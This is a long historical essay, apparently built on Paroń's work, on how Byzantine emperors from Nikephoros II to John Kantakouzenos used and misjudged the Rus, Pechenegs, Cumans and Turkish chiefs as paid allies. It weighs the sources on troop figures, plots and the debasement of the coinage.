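Constantinople had paid Bulgaria yearly since the peace of 927. When envoys from Peter, the Bulgarian tsar, came to collect the money in 965 or 966, Nikephoros ordered his men to slap them in the face, called their ruler a gnawer of leather, and promised to come and pay the tribute in person. The Bulgarians may not have been entitled to the money. Talbot and Sullivan cite a suggestion that it was for the upkeep of Peter's Byzantine wife, Maria, who had probably died a few years earlier.

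Nikephoros took some border forts but turned back when he saw that the country beyond them was all forest, cliffs and marsh. The Bulgarians had destroyed several Byzantine armies in such places, and in 811 they had killed an earlier emperor called Nikephoros. Byzantium was also winning a war against the Arabs in Cilicia and Syria, which a long campaign in Bulgaria would have interrupted. If somebody else weakened Bulgaria, Nikephoros could keep his army in the east.

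Nikephoros chose Sviatoslav, the son of the Igor who had attacked Constantinople in 941. In 965 Sviatoslav had wrecked the Khazar state and taken the fortress of Sarkel on the Don. Cherson could easily have been next, so Nikephoros had a second reason to want Sviatoslav busy on the Danube.

Paroń still finds it puzzling that Nikephoros chose the Rus over the Pechenegs, who lived next to Bulgaria, had been allies of the empire, and showed no great political ambitions. He thinks Nikephoros considered the Pechenegs too wild and unpredictable. Nikephoros may also have wanted more than a raid. Pecheneg horsemen could plunder the countryside, but the Rus fought on foot, came by boat and could storm a fortress. The drawback was that the Rus could also hold the Bulgarian towns they captured.

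### Kalokyros's mission

In 966 or 967 Nikephoros gave the rank of patrician to Kalokyros, the son of Cherson's chief magistrate, and sent him to the Rus with 1,500 pounds of gold. At 72 solidi to the pound, this was 108,000 solidi, which falls between the yearly sums Maurice promised the Avars in 585 and 598. *The Infamous Svjatoslav* (Hanak 1995) converts the gold to 180,000 solidi, which looks like a mistake.

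According to Leo the Deacon, Kalokyros made his own bargain with Sviatoslav. Sviatoslav would conquer Bulgaria and keep it, then help Kalokyros become emperor in return for vast sums from the imperial treasury. The two men became sworn brothers.

Leo can hardly have known what they said to each other in private. He also admired Nikephoros, so he had reason to blame a treacherous envoy rather than a bad plan. But Kalokyros did stay with the Rus. He was living in Preslav, the Bulgarian capital, when John's army arrived there in 971.

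Sviatoslav could see for himself that Bulgaria was worth having. In the *Primary Chronicle* he says he would rather live at Pereiaslavets, on the lower Danube, than in Kiev. The town received gold, silk and wine from the empire, silver and horses from the Czechs and Magyars, and furs, wax, honey and slaves from Rus. Owning such a town was worth more than a single payment of 1,500 pounds. Leo mentions no hostages from Sviatoslav, though Constantine's envoys took them from the Pechenegs. The only sign that Nikephoros held back any of the money is John's later offer to give Sviatoslav the pay his predecessor had "promised".

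### Nikephoros changes sides

Sviatoslav reached the Danube in 967 or 968, beat a Bulgarian army and drove the survivors into the fortress of Dorostolon, now Silistra. Peter had an epileptic attack when he heard the news and died in January 969.

Nikephoros mounted artillery on the walls of Constantinople and stretched an iron chain across the water, probably at the mouth of the harbour. Leo writes that Nikephoros thought it unwise to fight both the Rus and the Bulgarians and decided to win one of them over. Since Kalokyros had turned Sviatoslav against him, he chose the Bulgarians. In 968 or 969 his envoys reminded them that they were fellow Christians and asked for princesses to marry the two boys who were nominally his co-emperors. The Bulgarians sent the princesses and pleaded for help against the Rus. Nikephoros had sent no help by December 969, when his general John Tzimiskes had him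 murdered and took the throne as John I.

### The attack on Kiev

In 968, while Sviatoslav was in Bulgaria, the Pechenegs attacked Kiev, where his mother and sons were living. He hurried home, drove the attackers into the steppe and made peace with them.

Many historians assume that Nikephoros arranged the Pecheneg attack. That would have followed Constantine's advice, and the attack did get Sviatoslav out of Bulgaria for a time. Paroń disagrees. The *Primary Chronicle*, the only source for the attack, mentions no outside power. The Pechenegs usually struck Rus when its army was away, and they had their own reasons to fear Sviatoslav. He had just destroyed the Khazar state, which had shielded them from the Uzes further east, and stationed men at Sarkel, on the edge of Pecheneg land. Other historians suspect that the Bulgarians arranged the attack, because they needed to be rid of him more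 urgently than Nikephoros did.

The dates don't support the case against Nikephoros. If he turned to the Bulgarians only in 969, he may still have regarded Sviatoslav as his own hired man in 968. The monks in Kiev don't mention a Byzantine bribe. That proves little, since they might never have heard of one, but the story also makes sense without one.

The attack gained the Bulgarians only a short rest. Sviatoslav came back in 969 with Magyar and Pecheneg allies, and Bulgarians joined him too. Paroń estimates that Sviatoslav had no more than 1,500 to 2,000 Pechenegs with him, and thinks he took them partly as hostages, so that their relatives would leave Kiev alone. He also points out that the alliances with the Magyars and Bulgarians made it harder for Constantinople to turn those peoples against Sviatoslav. Sviatoslav's father had done the same in 944, recruiting the emperor's likeliest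 allies before the emperor could.

### John tries money, then Arcadiopolis

By the end of 969 Sviatoslav held Preslav, had Peter's son Boris II in his power, and had stormed Philippopolis, now Plovdiv. Leo repeats a report that Sviatoslav hung 20,000 captives on stakes there.

John asked Sviatoslav to go home in return for the pay that Nikephoros had promised him. Sviatoslav demanded a huge sum, with a ransom for every town and prisoner he had taken. If the Romans would not pay, he said, they should leave Europe and move to Asia. Leo probably wrote these speeches himself, but the rise in price is believable, because the job Sviatoslav was hired for had given him towns and prisoners to sell back.

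His army then crossed the mountains into Thrace. In the spring of 970 John's brother-in-law, Bardas Skleros, met it near Arcadiopolis, now Lüleburgaz, within a few days' march of Constantinople. Skleros hid two of his three divisions in the woods and attacked with the third. The hidden men then struck the enemy from behind. Skylitzes adds that the Byzantines pretended to retreat to draw the enemy into the trap. Chatzelis (2025), in *Military Tactics and Literary Strategies*, argues that Skylitzes took stratagems from ancient history to improve the reputations of aristocratic families, so the feigned retreat may come partly from his reading.

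The table gives the main troop figures for the war.

| Occasion | Leo the Deacon | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| First invasion | 60,000 Rus against 30,000 Bulgarians | None |
| Second invasion | No total | 10,000 Rus in the *Primary Chronicle*; 308,000 men in Skylitzes |
| Arcadiopolis, 970 | Over 30,000 against at most 10,000 Byzantines | 12,000 Byzantines in Skylitzes; Paroń thinks the sides were about equal |
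| Byzantine dead at Arcadiopolis | 55 | 25 in Skylitzes |
| John's advance force, 971 | 15,000 infantry and 13,000 cavalry | None |
| Dorostolon, 971 | 60,000 Rus, of whom 22,000 survived | None |

Leo's numbers for the Rus cannot all be right. He says that about 35,000 of Sviatoslav's men and allies died at Arcadiopolis and Preslav, but that Sviatoslav had 60,000 again at Dorostolon. Leo's figure of 22,000 survivors might come from a real count, because John's officers issued grain to each man. His figure of 38,000 dead seems to be 60,000 minus 22,000. Paroń reports that specialists accept the *Chronicle*'s figure of 10,000 for the Rus themselves, and he adds at most half as many allies. If that is correct, even 22,000 survivors is too many.

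The victory at Arcadiopolis saved Constantinople from attack but left Sviatoslav in Bulgaria. John couldn't follow it up because Nikephoros's nephew Bardas Phokas rebelled in Asia Minor, and Skleros had to leave to fight him.

### The campaign of 971

In the spring of 971 John sent more than 300 ships to the Danube, some armed with Greek fire, to stop the Rus from escaping by river. He took the army through the mountain passes just before Easter. His officers thought this reckless, but John told his men that the enemy would never expect an emperor to miss the Easter ceremonies. The Rus had left the passes unguarded.

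John took Preslav in two days, on about 13 April. Kalokyros had already fled by night to Sviatoslav at Dorostolon. John greeted the captured Boris as ruler of the Bulgarians and said he had come to avenge them. But according to Leo, many Bulgarians died at Preslav fighting beside the Rus, because they blamed the Romans for bringing the Rus into their country. Other towns began to go over to John, and Sviatoslav responded by killing 300 Bulgarian nobles and imprisoning many others.

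The siege of Dorostolon lasted until late July. The Rus came out repeatedly to fight, and once they killed John Kourkouas, the commander of the siege engines, who had ridden at them drunk after lunch. They mistook him for the emperor because of his gilded harness and stuck his head on a tower. The Byzantine fleet had blocked the river. Sviatoslav's nobles discussed escaping by boat at night but concluded that the Byzantines would burn their boats, as they had burned Igor's fleet.

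Byzantine cavalry won the last battle by riding round behind the Rus, and Sviatoslav asked for terms. Leo dates the battle to Friday 24 July, but 24 July fell on a Monday that year. Sviatoslav agreed to give up Dorostolon and his prisoners and to leave Bulgaria. According to Paroń, Sviatoslav also promised never to return, to leave Cherson alone and to help the empire in future wars. In exchange, John supplied grain, let the Rus sail away unharmed and renewed their right to trade at Constantinople. The two rulers met on the riverbank. John came on horseback in gilded armour, while Sviatoslav rowed up with his men, dressed in plain white clothes like theirs but cleaner.

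These were generous terms for a beaten enemy, and they suggest that John wanted the war over. It had kept him from the capital for about four months. During the siege, Nikephoros's brother Leo Phokas had secretly crossed to Constantinople and obtained copies of the palace keys, and only an informer stopped him from trying to seize the throne. Arab forces had also attacked Antioch, and John had needed a second army to hold them off.

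Nikephoros had hired Sviatoslav to avoid a campaign in Bulgaria, but his successor John had to fight a harder one there. John could win it because he had inherited an army with decades of experience fighting the Arabs, a fleet that could control the Danube, and siege engines. Justinian had left his successors nothing comparable to use against the Avars. John was also lucky that the Rus did not hold the mountain passes, where his 28,000 men might have been defeated as earlier Byzantine armies had been.

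### Sviatoslav's death

After making peace, John sent Theophilos, the archbishop of Euchaita, to renew the alliance with the Pechenegs. According to Skylitzes, whose report Paroń follows, Theophilos asked them to stay out of Bulgaria and to let Sviatoslav pass through their land on his way home. They agreed to everything except the safe passage.

Sviatoslav went up the Dnieper by boat, against the advice of his commander Sveneld. He found the Pechenegs waiting at the rapids, turned back, and wintered at Belobereg, where his men went hungry. When he tried again in the spring of 972, the Pecheneg chief Kuria killed him and most of those with him. Sveneld, who had probably gone by land, returned home.

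Talbot and Sullivan write that the Byzantines had bought the Pechenegs' support by then, and many Russian historians believe that John arranged the killing. He had a motive, since Sviatoslav had already come back to Bulgaria once, and he had an envoy among the Pechenegs at the right time. A secret request to kill Sviatoslav would not have appeared in a court record, though an honourable public request might well have. But the only surviving account of the embassy describes John's envoy asking for the opposite. The Pechenegs also had their own reasons to kill Sviatoslav. He had beaten them in 968 and had then taken some of their people to Arcadiopolis, where Paroń thinks the whole contingent may have died. Skylitzes writes that they were angry with him for making peace with the Romans. Paroń rejects the theory of a Byzantine plot, and the evidence supports him, though it comes from a Byzantine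 historian.

If he is right, the Pechenegs ignored the emperor's request when they killed Sviatoslav at the Dnieper rapids. Sviatoslav's death was certainly useful to the empire. His sons soon fell out with one another, and none of them tried to retake Bulgaria.

### The missing barrier

John annexed eastern Bulgaria instead of restoring Boris to power. He left a garrison at Dorostolon, took the Bulgarian crown to Constantinople, and dedicated it in Hagia Sophia. *A History of the Byzantine Empire* notes that he had captured the entire ruling family. His empire now reached the lower Danube, with the Pechenegs on the other side.

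So Bulgaria was part of the empire when Theophilos asked them in 971 to stay out of it. The historian Romilly Jenkins, whom Talbot and Sullivan cite, thought Nikephoros should have kept paying Peter and left Bulgaria as a buffer against the Magyars and the Rus.

Bulgaria had never been a very reliable buffer. Magyar raiders had got past it, and its own ruler Symeon had been more dangerous than anyone beyond it. But Peter had kept the peace for almost forty years, and his kingdom had its own reasons to resist invaders from the north. After 971 the emperor had to guard that stretch of the Danube with his own troops, and in the next century the Pechenegs crossed it in large numbers.

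## The Pechenegs inside the frontier, 1046–1091

Constantine VII had valued the Pechenegs because they could threaten the Rus, the Magyars and the Bulgarians. By 1018 his grandson, Basil II, no longer needed them against any of the three. Sviatoslav's son Vladimir had accepted baptism and married Basil's sister, Hungary was at peace with the empire, and Basil had finished conquering Bulgaria. Paroń concludes that these changes removed every reason the handbook gives for the alliance.

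With Bulgaria gone, the Pechenegs raided across the Danube in 1027 and again between 1032 and 1036, once reaching the borders of Thessalonica. In the spring of 1036 alone they raided three times and captured five Byzantine commanders. Archaeologists have found 121 settlements in the Dobrich district of north-eastern Bulgaria. Only 11 seem to have survived the raids, though later fighting probably destroyed some of the others.

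After each raid the Pechenegs went home. Paroń thinks they knew that settling south of the Danube would bring a large army against them, and saw no reason to risk it while their pastures were safe. But the Uzes were pushing them west, and by the 1040s the Pechenegs had lost at least half their territory. The handbook had named the Uzes as the people who could attack the Pechenegs, but it didn't cover where the Pechenegs would go if they lost. Like the Avars when they fled the Turks, the Pechenegs now needed land as well as presents, and the nearest country that looked like the steppe was on the emperor's side of the river.

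### Kegen and Tyrach

The Pechenegs' leader, Tyrach, came from a noble family. Byzantine writers describe him hiding in the Danube marshes in times of danger, while a commoner named Kegen won battles against the Uzes. Tyrach tried several times to have Kegen killed. Kegen escaped, won over two of the thirteen tribes, fought the other eleven and lost. In 1045 he took refuge on an island in the Danube near Dristra, formerly Dorostolon, and offered his services to the emperor Constantine IX.

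Constantine made Kegen a patrician and gave him land and three forts on the Danube, and a monk baptised his followers in the river. Skylitzes counts 20,000 followers, which Paroń takes to include families, with perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 fighting men. Kegen was soon crossing the river with one or two thousand men at a time, killing Tyrach's warriors and selling their women and children to the Byzantines as slaves.

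In *Unwanted Refugees*, Paroń praises the decision to take Kegen in, because the raids had wrecked the Danube defences and his men knew how to fight other nomads. Justinian had settled Kutrigur refugees for similar reasons, but the people he paid to attack the Kutrigurs lived beyond the Don. Kegen was attacking from imperial territory and held a Roman title, so Tyrach could reasonably blame the emperor. Tyrach's envoys complained that Constantine was sheltering a rebel against a people allied with the empire, and threatened war unless he restrained Kegen. Constantine refused and sent 100 ships to watch the Danube.

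Restraining Kegen might not have kept Tyrach away for long. The courtier and historian Michael Psellos confirms that the Pechenegs were under pressure from the Uzes, and Paroń thinks the feud only hastened a migration that was coming anyway. But Kegen's raids exposed Tyrach to attack from both sides, which made staying north of the river more dangerous. In the winter of 1046–47 the Danube froze, so the ships could no longer block the way, and Tyrach led his people across. Some historians date the crossing two years later.

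Skylitzes gives their number as 800,000. Paroń reasons that if Kegen's two tribes came to 20,000 people, Tyrach's eleven may have come to about 100,000. Oliver Schmitt, another historian of the migration, puts it at no more than 20,000. They arrived hungry, gorged on plundered food, wine and honey, and soon came down with dysentery that left them too ill to fight. Kegen persuaded the Byzantine commanders to attack at once, and Tyrach's people were soon at their mercy.

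### From clients to subjects

Kegen urged the commanders to kill all the adult men. Paroń suspects that he mainly wanted the chiefs dead, so that he could take over their followers. The commanders considered the proposal barbaric and ungodly, and the government instead disarmed the Pechenegs and settled them on thinly populated land around Niš and Sofia, and around Ovče Pole in what is now North Macedonia. They were to farm, pay tribute and supply recruits. Tyrach and 140 other leaders went to Constantinople, where they were baptized and received titles and presents. In a speech that spring, the bishop John Mauropous declared that baptism had turned a wild horde into a "holy people".

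Constantine VII had wanted the Pechenegs only to keep a bargain, but Constantine IX expected them to give up their herds, weapons and chiefs all at once, even though they had no tradition of living under an emperor.

In 1048 Constantine IX was expecting an attack by the Seljuk Turks. According to Skylitzes, he armed 15,000 Pecheneg horsemen and sent them east under four of their own chiefs, with a Byzantine patrician as their guide. Schmitt puts the number at 2,000 at most. Shortly after crossing the Bosporus, the horsemen stopped to discuss whether to carry on or hold out in the mountains of Bithynia, but a chief named Kataleim persuaded them to go back to their own people. They tried to kill the guide, who escaped, and then they swam back across the strait. The Pecheneg settlers around Sofia joined them, armed with axes and scythes. Together they crossed the mountains to a district of pasture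 and streams called the Hundred Hills, probably in or near southern Dobrudja.

### How Constantine lost Kegen

Constantine still had Tyrach in Constantinople and Kegen on his side. He summoned Kegen, who camped outside the walls with his men. Three Pechenegs attacked Kegen during the night and wounded him badly. Paroń thinks the chiefs in the capital probably sent them. Kegen's sons chained the attackers to a cart and took their father into the city on it. The attackers told the emperor that Kegen had been planning to plunder Constantinople and join the revolt, and Constantine believed them. He let them go, imprisoned Kegen and his sons, and tried to disarm Kegen's followers, who slipped away in the dark and joined the rebels.

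In 1049 the rebels beat a Byzantine army near Yambol. Constantine then gave Tyrach and the other chiefs presents and released them because they promised to persuade their people to make peace, but he was also bringing regiments from the eastern frontier to attack the rebels. Once free, the chiefs warned the rebels and rejoined them. The commander of the new army was so confident that he brought ropes for tying up prisoners, but the Pechenegs routed him. They beat another army near Adrianople in June 1050.

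Next the emperor released Kegen and sent him to win back some of the Pechenegs. Kegen's seals from this time, found at Dristra, name him as magistros, a rank higher than patrician, and ruler of "Patzinacia", the Pecheneg country. Some Pechenegs promised to do whatever he asked, but when he went to meet them they killed him and cut up his body. Kegen had been useful in 1045 because two tribes followed him. By 1051 his followers had been with the rebels for about two years, and the emperor could not give him an army to replace them.

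Constantine had more success when he stopped looking for a decisive battle. He brought in 20,000 mounted archers from the east, and his generals avoided the main Pecheneg force and ambushed raiding parties. In 1053, however, he sent a large army to besiege the Pechenegs at Preslav. It ran short of food, and Tyrach destroyed it as it retreated through the mountain passes. Constantine agreed to a thirty-year truce. The terms do not survive, but the Pechenegs stayed where they were and received subsidies to keep the peace.

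### Could the settlement have worked?

Paroń blames Emperor Constantine for reuniting the Pechenegs. Constantine drove away Kegen's men, then gave the rebels back their chiefs. The court had also put steppe herders in hill country and told them to farm. Paroń attributes such mistakes to ignorance, since educated Byzantines knew nomads largely from stock descriptions in ancient books. He calls it a myth that centuries of contact had taught the government to understand them.

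He then softens this verdict by comparing Constantine with King Béla IV of Hungary, who took in a large group of Cumans fleeing the Mongols in 1239. That went badly at first too. Hungarians murdered the Cuman khan, and his people ravaged the south of the kingdom and left for Bulgaria. But in 1246 Béla invited them back, gave most of them land on a plain that resembled the steppe, and married his son to a khan's daughter. This time they stayed, although Hungarians still complained about their pagan customs in the fourteenth century. Béla had the advantage of settling them in the middle of his kingdom, whereas the Pechenegs lived in a remote province behind a mountain range.

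In his book on the Pechenegs, Paroń suggests that subsidies, military service and conversion could have made them loyal subjects if the empire had had more time. The historian Florin Curta is more optimistic, arguing that the differences between the Pechenegs and their neighbours faded quickly in the 1050s and 1060s. Paroń replies that the graves and ornaments are too few, and too hard to assign to any one people, to show this. Ozanalp (2008), in *Constantine Monomachos' role in the eleventh century crisis of the Byzantine Empire*, argues that historians should not blame the emperor for the empire's social, economic and political troubles. It is fair not to hold one man responsible for everything, but his decision to release Tyrach while sending an army against Tyrach's people is hard to excuse.

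The court missed another opportunity in 1064, when the Uzes crossed the Danube, defeated the frontier troops and plundered as far as Greece. The emperor, Constantine X, tried diplomacy and then left the capital with an escort of 150. Paroń finds no sign that he asked the Pechenegs for help, though they had hated the Uzes for generations. Disease and hunger weakened the Uzes, most of them turned back, and the Pechenegs and Bulgarians attacked the stragglers. The handbook had recommended paying the Pechenegs to attack the Uzes, but they made this attack for their own reasons.

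### The coinage

During these years the nomisma, as the solidus was now called, began to lose its gold. Constantine IX issued four versions, each with less gold than the last, and according to MoneyMuseum's *Byzantine Empire, Constantine IX Monomachus, Histamenon*, he changed the design on the back each time. Weapons and Warfare's *Battle of Mantzikert* puts the gold content at 81 per cent by the end of his reign and 10 per cent in the 1080s. It adds that people could see the difference and demanded the old coins.

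Kaplanis (2003), in *The Debasement of the “Dollar of the Middle Ages”*, argues that Constantine debased the coin to pay for the Pecheneg war. He rejects the widely held view that a growing economy needed more coins. At 81 per cent gold, the treasury could strike nearly a quarter more coins from the same amount of gold, which would have tempted an emperor who repeatedly had to replace lost armies. But Weapons and Warfare dates the start of the debasement to before Constantine's reign. If this is right, the war can explain only why the debasement sped up.

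Debasing the coinage could have weakened the policy by making the emperor's payments worth less. A payment of 7,200 nomismata contained 100 pounds of gold in Basil II's day and about 10 pounds in the 1080s. But chiefs didn't have to accept payment in coin. In 1077 or 1078 the Pechenegs besieged Adrianople, and Nikephoros Bryennios, who was trying to seize the throne, bought them off with 100 pounds of gold, expensive cloth and silver dishes. They then fought for him at Galabrye, where they chased off part of the enemy's army and went back to loot Bryennios's own camp.

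The shortage of money did more damage when it led the chief minister, Nikephoritzes, to end the annual subsidies to the towns on the lower Danube in the early 1070s. This saved a modest sum, but the government lost control of the frontier. Some of the towns rebelled and allied with the Pechenegs, and in 1075 a joint army reached the outskirts of Constantinople. The towns controlled the river crossings, and by 1078 Cumans from the steppe beyond were coming over to raid alongside the Pechenegs.

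### Alexios at Dristra

Alexios I became emperor in 1081. The Seljuks had taken the interior of Anatolia, so he depended on the Balkan provinces, which the Pechenegs were plundering almost every year. Meško (2014), in *Anna Komnene's Narrative of the War Against the Scythians*, examines how precisely the *Alexiad* describes Alexios's war with the Pechenegs and rates the work as a very valuable source overall.

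Anna Komnene writes in *The Alexiad* that her father, Alexios I, often tried to divide the Pechenegs by winning some of them over, but not one deserted to him, even in secret. This is easy to believe, since she usually praised his cunning. Constantine VII's envoys had been able to deal with one Pecheneg prince and ignore the rest. By Alexios's time, the Pechenegs lived close together inside the empire, and he was a threat to all of them.

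In the summer of 1087 Alexios decided to attack the Pechenegs north of the mountains. Several older officers objected, including Bryennios, whom an earlier emperor had blinded for his rebellion. Bryennios told Alexios that if he crossed the mountains he would find out whose horses were fastest. The Pechenegs sent 150 envoys to ask for peace and offered to supply 30,000 horsemen whenever he wanted them. Alexios assumed they were playing for time. A secretary had just told him to expect a solar eclipse, so he announced that a sign from heaven that day would prove the envoys insincere. The sun went dark within two hours, and he sent the envoys to Constantinople under guard, but they killed their guards on the way and escaped.

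Alexios broke into Dristra but could not take its two citadels. Tatos, the local ruler, had gone to fetch the Cumans. The Pechenegs fought from behind their wagons from morning until evening. Then, according to Anna, another 36,000 men arrived to help them, and the Byzantine army ran. Alexios fled too, cutting his way through the Pecheneg line. One of the officers he had ransomed from the Pechenegs cost him 40,000 coins. At the old standard that was about 556 pounds of gold, but if he paid in the debased coins of the 1080s, it was closer to 56.

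The Pechenegs' Cuman allies arrived after the battle and asked for a share of the loot. When the Pechenegs refused, the Cumans attacked and beat them. Alexios had spent years trying to turn the Pechenegs against each other, but he had no part in this quarrel. He and the Pechenegs both feared that the Cumans would return, so they made peace late in 1087. The Pechenegs broke it the following spring, once they no longer expected a Cuman attack or a Cuman alliance with Alexios.

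For the next three years Alexios harassed them in Thrace but could not drive them out. They had begun to spend the winter south of the mountains, and in 1090 they fought him at Tzouroulon, quite close to the capital.

### Levounion

The Pechenegs then gained an ally at sea. Tzachas, a Turkish emir who ruled Smyrna, now Izmir, had built a fleet and taken Lesbos, Samos and Chios. He had been a prisoner at the Byzantine court, and knew that Constantinople would be hard to take without ships. Early in 1091 he urged the Pechenegs to seize the Gallipoli peninsula, which would have cut the city off from the Aegean. Unlike the Avars' Persian allies in 626, Tzachas could bring his troops over by sea. Alexios fortified the port of Ainos, at the mouth of the river Maritsa, to keep Tzachas and the Pechenegs from joining forces.

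That spring a Cuman army, which Paroń puts at 40,000 men, arrived under two leaders, Togortak and Maniak. Historians disagree about whether Alexios had sent for them. Vasiliev's history, on Ellopos, says he appealed to the Cuman khans, invited them to Constantinople and entertained them lavishly, following the usual Byzantine practice of setting one barbarian people against another. In Paroń's account, their arrival made his position worse, and he then had to win them over. *The Cuman Campaigns in 1091* treats the question of who invited them as unresolved, and asks whether the same Cumans went on to attack Hungary that year. If Paroń is right, Alexios deserves credit more for quick bargaining than for planning.

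Alexios had good reason to fear his new allies. The Cumans had been raiding Thrace with the Pechenegs since 1078, and in 1087 they had come to the Danube to fight against him. Paroń thinks that if the two peoples had combined, they would certainly have defeated him. Alexios made the Cumans swear an oath and give him hostages, as Constantine VII's envoys had done with the Pechenegs. The Pechenegs, meanwhile, sent him offers of peace while secretly negotiating with the Cumans. Alexios delayed his answer while he collected more troops. Despite the oath and the hostages, the Cumans could have changed sides at any point, but they had quarrelled with the Pechenegs over loot less than four years before.

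On 29 April 1091 the Byzantines and Cumans attacked the Pechenegs at Levounion, a hill near the lower Maritsa, and by the end of the day had destroyed them as an independent people. That night Byzantine soldiers killed many of the captives, including women and children. When Kegen proposed killing the captured men in 1047, Byzantine commanders had called the idea barbaric. Alexios settled a large group of survivors in Moglena, in Macedonia, where they supplied light cavalry for the army.

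Meško (2023), in *Alexios I Komnenos in the Balkans, 1081–1095*, considers Alexios a capable ruler and a resourceful commander, though his Balkan wars left him unable to attempt a full reconquest of the east before 1095. He won at Levounion with help from beyond the frontier, after failing to find any inside it. The Cumans were safer partners than Kegen because they had the steppe to go back to and did not need the emperor's land. But in 1095 Togortak came back and invaded the Balkans in support of a man who claimed to be Leo, a son of the former emperor Romanos IV. According to Anna, the real Leo had died fighting for Alexios at Dristra.

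Alexios drove the Cumans out. During the twelfth century, emperors from his family hired small groups of Cumans as soldiers, but Paroń finds no case where they tried to use the Cumans against another state, even Hungary, which was competing with the empire for the Balkans. He attributes this partly to bitter memories of the Pechenegs. The Hungarian kings seem to have been less cautious, since Cuman raids on the empire sometimes coincided with Hungarian attacks.

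## Rival emperors hire Turkish armies, 1078–1354

Alexios was short of soldiers for his Pecheneg war partly because the empire had just lost most of Anatolia. The Turks who took it had left the Central Asian steppe by a southern route, through Iran, under the Seljuk sultans. In 1071 the sultan Alp Arslan captured the emperor Romanos IV at Manzikert, near Lake Van. According to *The aftermath of the battle of Manzikert 1071* (2019), the political consequences were far worse than the losses on the battlefield. Alp Arslan made a treaty with Romanos and let him go, but the Doukas family had seized power in Constantinople, and they defeated and blinded him. For the next ten years Byzantine generals fought one another for the throne, and several of them hired Turks. Turkish chiefs could now choose between offers from rival emperors, as emperors had long done with rival peoples beyond the frontier.

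### Turks against Normans

The earliest of these bargains still looked like the old policy. In 1073 a Norman mercenary, Roussel de Bailleul, deserted the imperial army and began collecting taxes from towns in central Anatolia. He defeated and captured John Doukas, the uncle of Emperor Michael VII, then camped across the water from Constantinople with some 3,000 men and proclaimed John emperor. Michael hired a Turkish chief named Artouch, who captured both men and sold Roussel back to his wife and John back to the court. Beihammer (2017), in *Byzantium and the Emergence of Muslim-Turkish Anatolia, ca. 1040–1130*, takes this as a sign that the Turks had no political plans yet, since they could have kept John as an emperor of their own.

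Roussel was soon collecting taxes again further east. In 1075 Michael sent the young Alexios Komnenos after him, and Alexios persuaded another Turkish chief, Toutach, to seize Roussel for a price. Riots broke out when Alexios tried to raise the money in the town of Amaseia, whose leading men had been working with Roussel. Alexios restored order by pretending to blind Roussel.

The historian Michael Attaleiates thought Emperor Michael VII should have kept Roussel to fight the Turks, but Beihammer argues that in 1074 Roussel's Normans were the more immediate threat to the government. Even so, they had been strong enough to beat off Turkish raids, and the emperor had no army to replace them.

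### Gold for Botaneiates's Turks, towns for Melissenos's

In October 1077 the general Nikephoros Botaneiates rebelled in western Anatolia. Michael's government asked Sulayman, a Seljuk prince whose men controlled the roads around Nicaea, to stop him. But Botaneiates was accompanied by Chrysoskoulos, a Turkish nobleman who had fled from Alp Arslan years before. Chrysoskoulos persuaded Sulayman to stand aside in return for money, and Sulayman and his brothers then joined the rebellion.

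Botaneiates became emperor in March 1078. Attaleiates writes that the brothers received presents from the treasury every day, and that their commanders left the city with their hands and bags full of gold and fine cloth. Soon afterwards, 2,000 of the brothers' men fought for Botaneiates at Galabrye, in Thrace, against Nikephoros Bryennios, who had hired Pechenegs. Alexios, who commanded the emperor's army, was losing until the Turks arrived. They drew the enemy into an ambush and captured Bryennios.

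Two years later another claimant, Nikephoros Melissenos, put on an emperor's red shoes and went round the towns of western Anatolia, whose people were ready to accept him as their ruler. According to the rebel Bryennios's descendant and namesake, who wrote a history of these years, Melissenos then handed the towns over to his Turkish allies against his will. He also took Nicaea. Shortly before Alexios seized the throne in April 1081, Melissenos agreed to give up his claim in return for the title of Caesar, which Alexios granted him after becoming emperor, but the Turkish garrisons stayed.

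Beihammer considers this the decisive change. For years the Turks had raided the countryside, but they could not take a fortified town by themselves. Once inside, they could use the Byzantine tax system to collect money every year, whether or not the emperor sent them silk or gold.

Frankopan suspects that historians loyal to Alexios blamed Melissenos for losing towns that fell after Alexios came to power. Beihammer agrees that they were unfair to Melissenos, but he points out that Sulayman already held Nicaea firmly when he and Alexios made a treaty in 1081, a few weeks after Alexios's coup. Sulayman could hardly have taken such a strong city in that time. This is a good argument about Nicaea, but it doesn't establish when the other towns fell.

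A claimant had strong reasons to accept such a bargain. If he was defeated, he could be blinded, as Romanos had been, while the loss of a distant town would harm the whole empire and could perhaps be reversed later. NovoScriptorium's *Mercenaries in the Late Eastern Roman (‘Byzantine’) Empire* (2019) also reports the view that emperors hired foreigners because they distrusted their own commanders. That distrust was reasonable, since so many generals were in revolt.

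### Sulayman stays at Nicaea

Like the Avars and the Pechenegs before him, Sulayman had nowhere to go back to. His father had rebelled against the sultan, and after a failed venture in Syria, Sulayman and his brothers had fled into Anatolia.

Alexios could not force Sulayman out. Anna Komnene writes that her father began his reign with about 300 poor soldiers, a few foreign troops and no large reserve of money, just as the Norman duke Robert Guiscard was preparing to invade from Italy. Alexios sent men along the coast in rowing boats at night to attack small groups of Turks, and gradually pushed the Turks back from the shore opposite the capital. He then bought peace with gifts and fixed the frontier at the river Drakon. Beihammer calls this the first formal treaty between an emperor and a Seljuk chief, and in practice it recognised an independent state on imperial soil. Sulayman later sent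 troops, 7,000 according to Pears's *The Fall of Constantinople*, to fight the Normans.

Alexios had some success with the old method. According to Ellopos, he turned the next sultan of Nicaea against Tzachas, the emir who had allied with the Pechenegs in 1091, and the sultan invited Tzachas, his own father-in-law, to a feast and killed him. The armies of the First Crusade, crossing Anatolia from 1097, then helped Alexios recover much of the west. In the early thirteenth century, according to Qalam, Greek rulers at Nicaea and Trebizond stabilised the frontier with the Turks. The losses of 1081 were therefore serious but partly reversible.

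### Kantakouzenos hires Umur

By then the empire had broken up. The Fourth Crusade captured Constantinople in 1204. The rulers of Nicaea won the city back in 1261, but their successors lost almost all of Anatolia. By the 1330s several Turkish emirates (principalities) held the land facing the empire. They were often rivals, which should have given an emperor a chance to set them against each other.

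Rival Byzantines competed for Turkish soldiers. NovoScriptorium's *Turkic immigrants in the Eastern Roman State* (2019), an extract from Rustam Shukurov's book on the Byzantine Turks, dates the first known case to 1322, when Emperor Andronikos II sent Turks against his own grandson. Turks fought in every round of civil war after that, and both sides came to see north-western Anatolia as a source of cheap troops.

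The worst of these wars began in 1341, when Andronikos III died and left a nine-year-old heir, John V. Andronikos's friend and chief commander, John Kantakouzenos, claimed the throne as senior emperor. A regency under the boy's mother, Anna of Savoy, held Constantinople against him.

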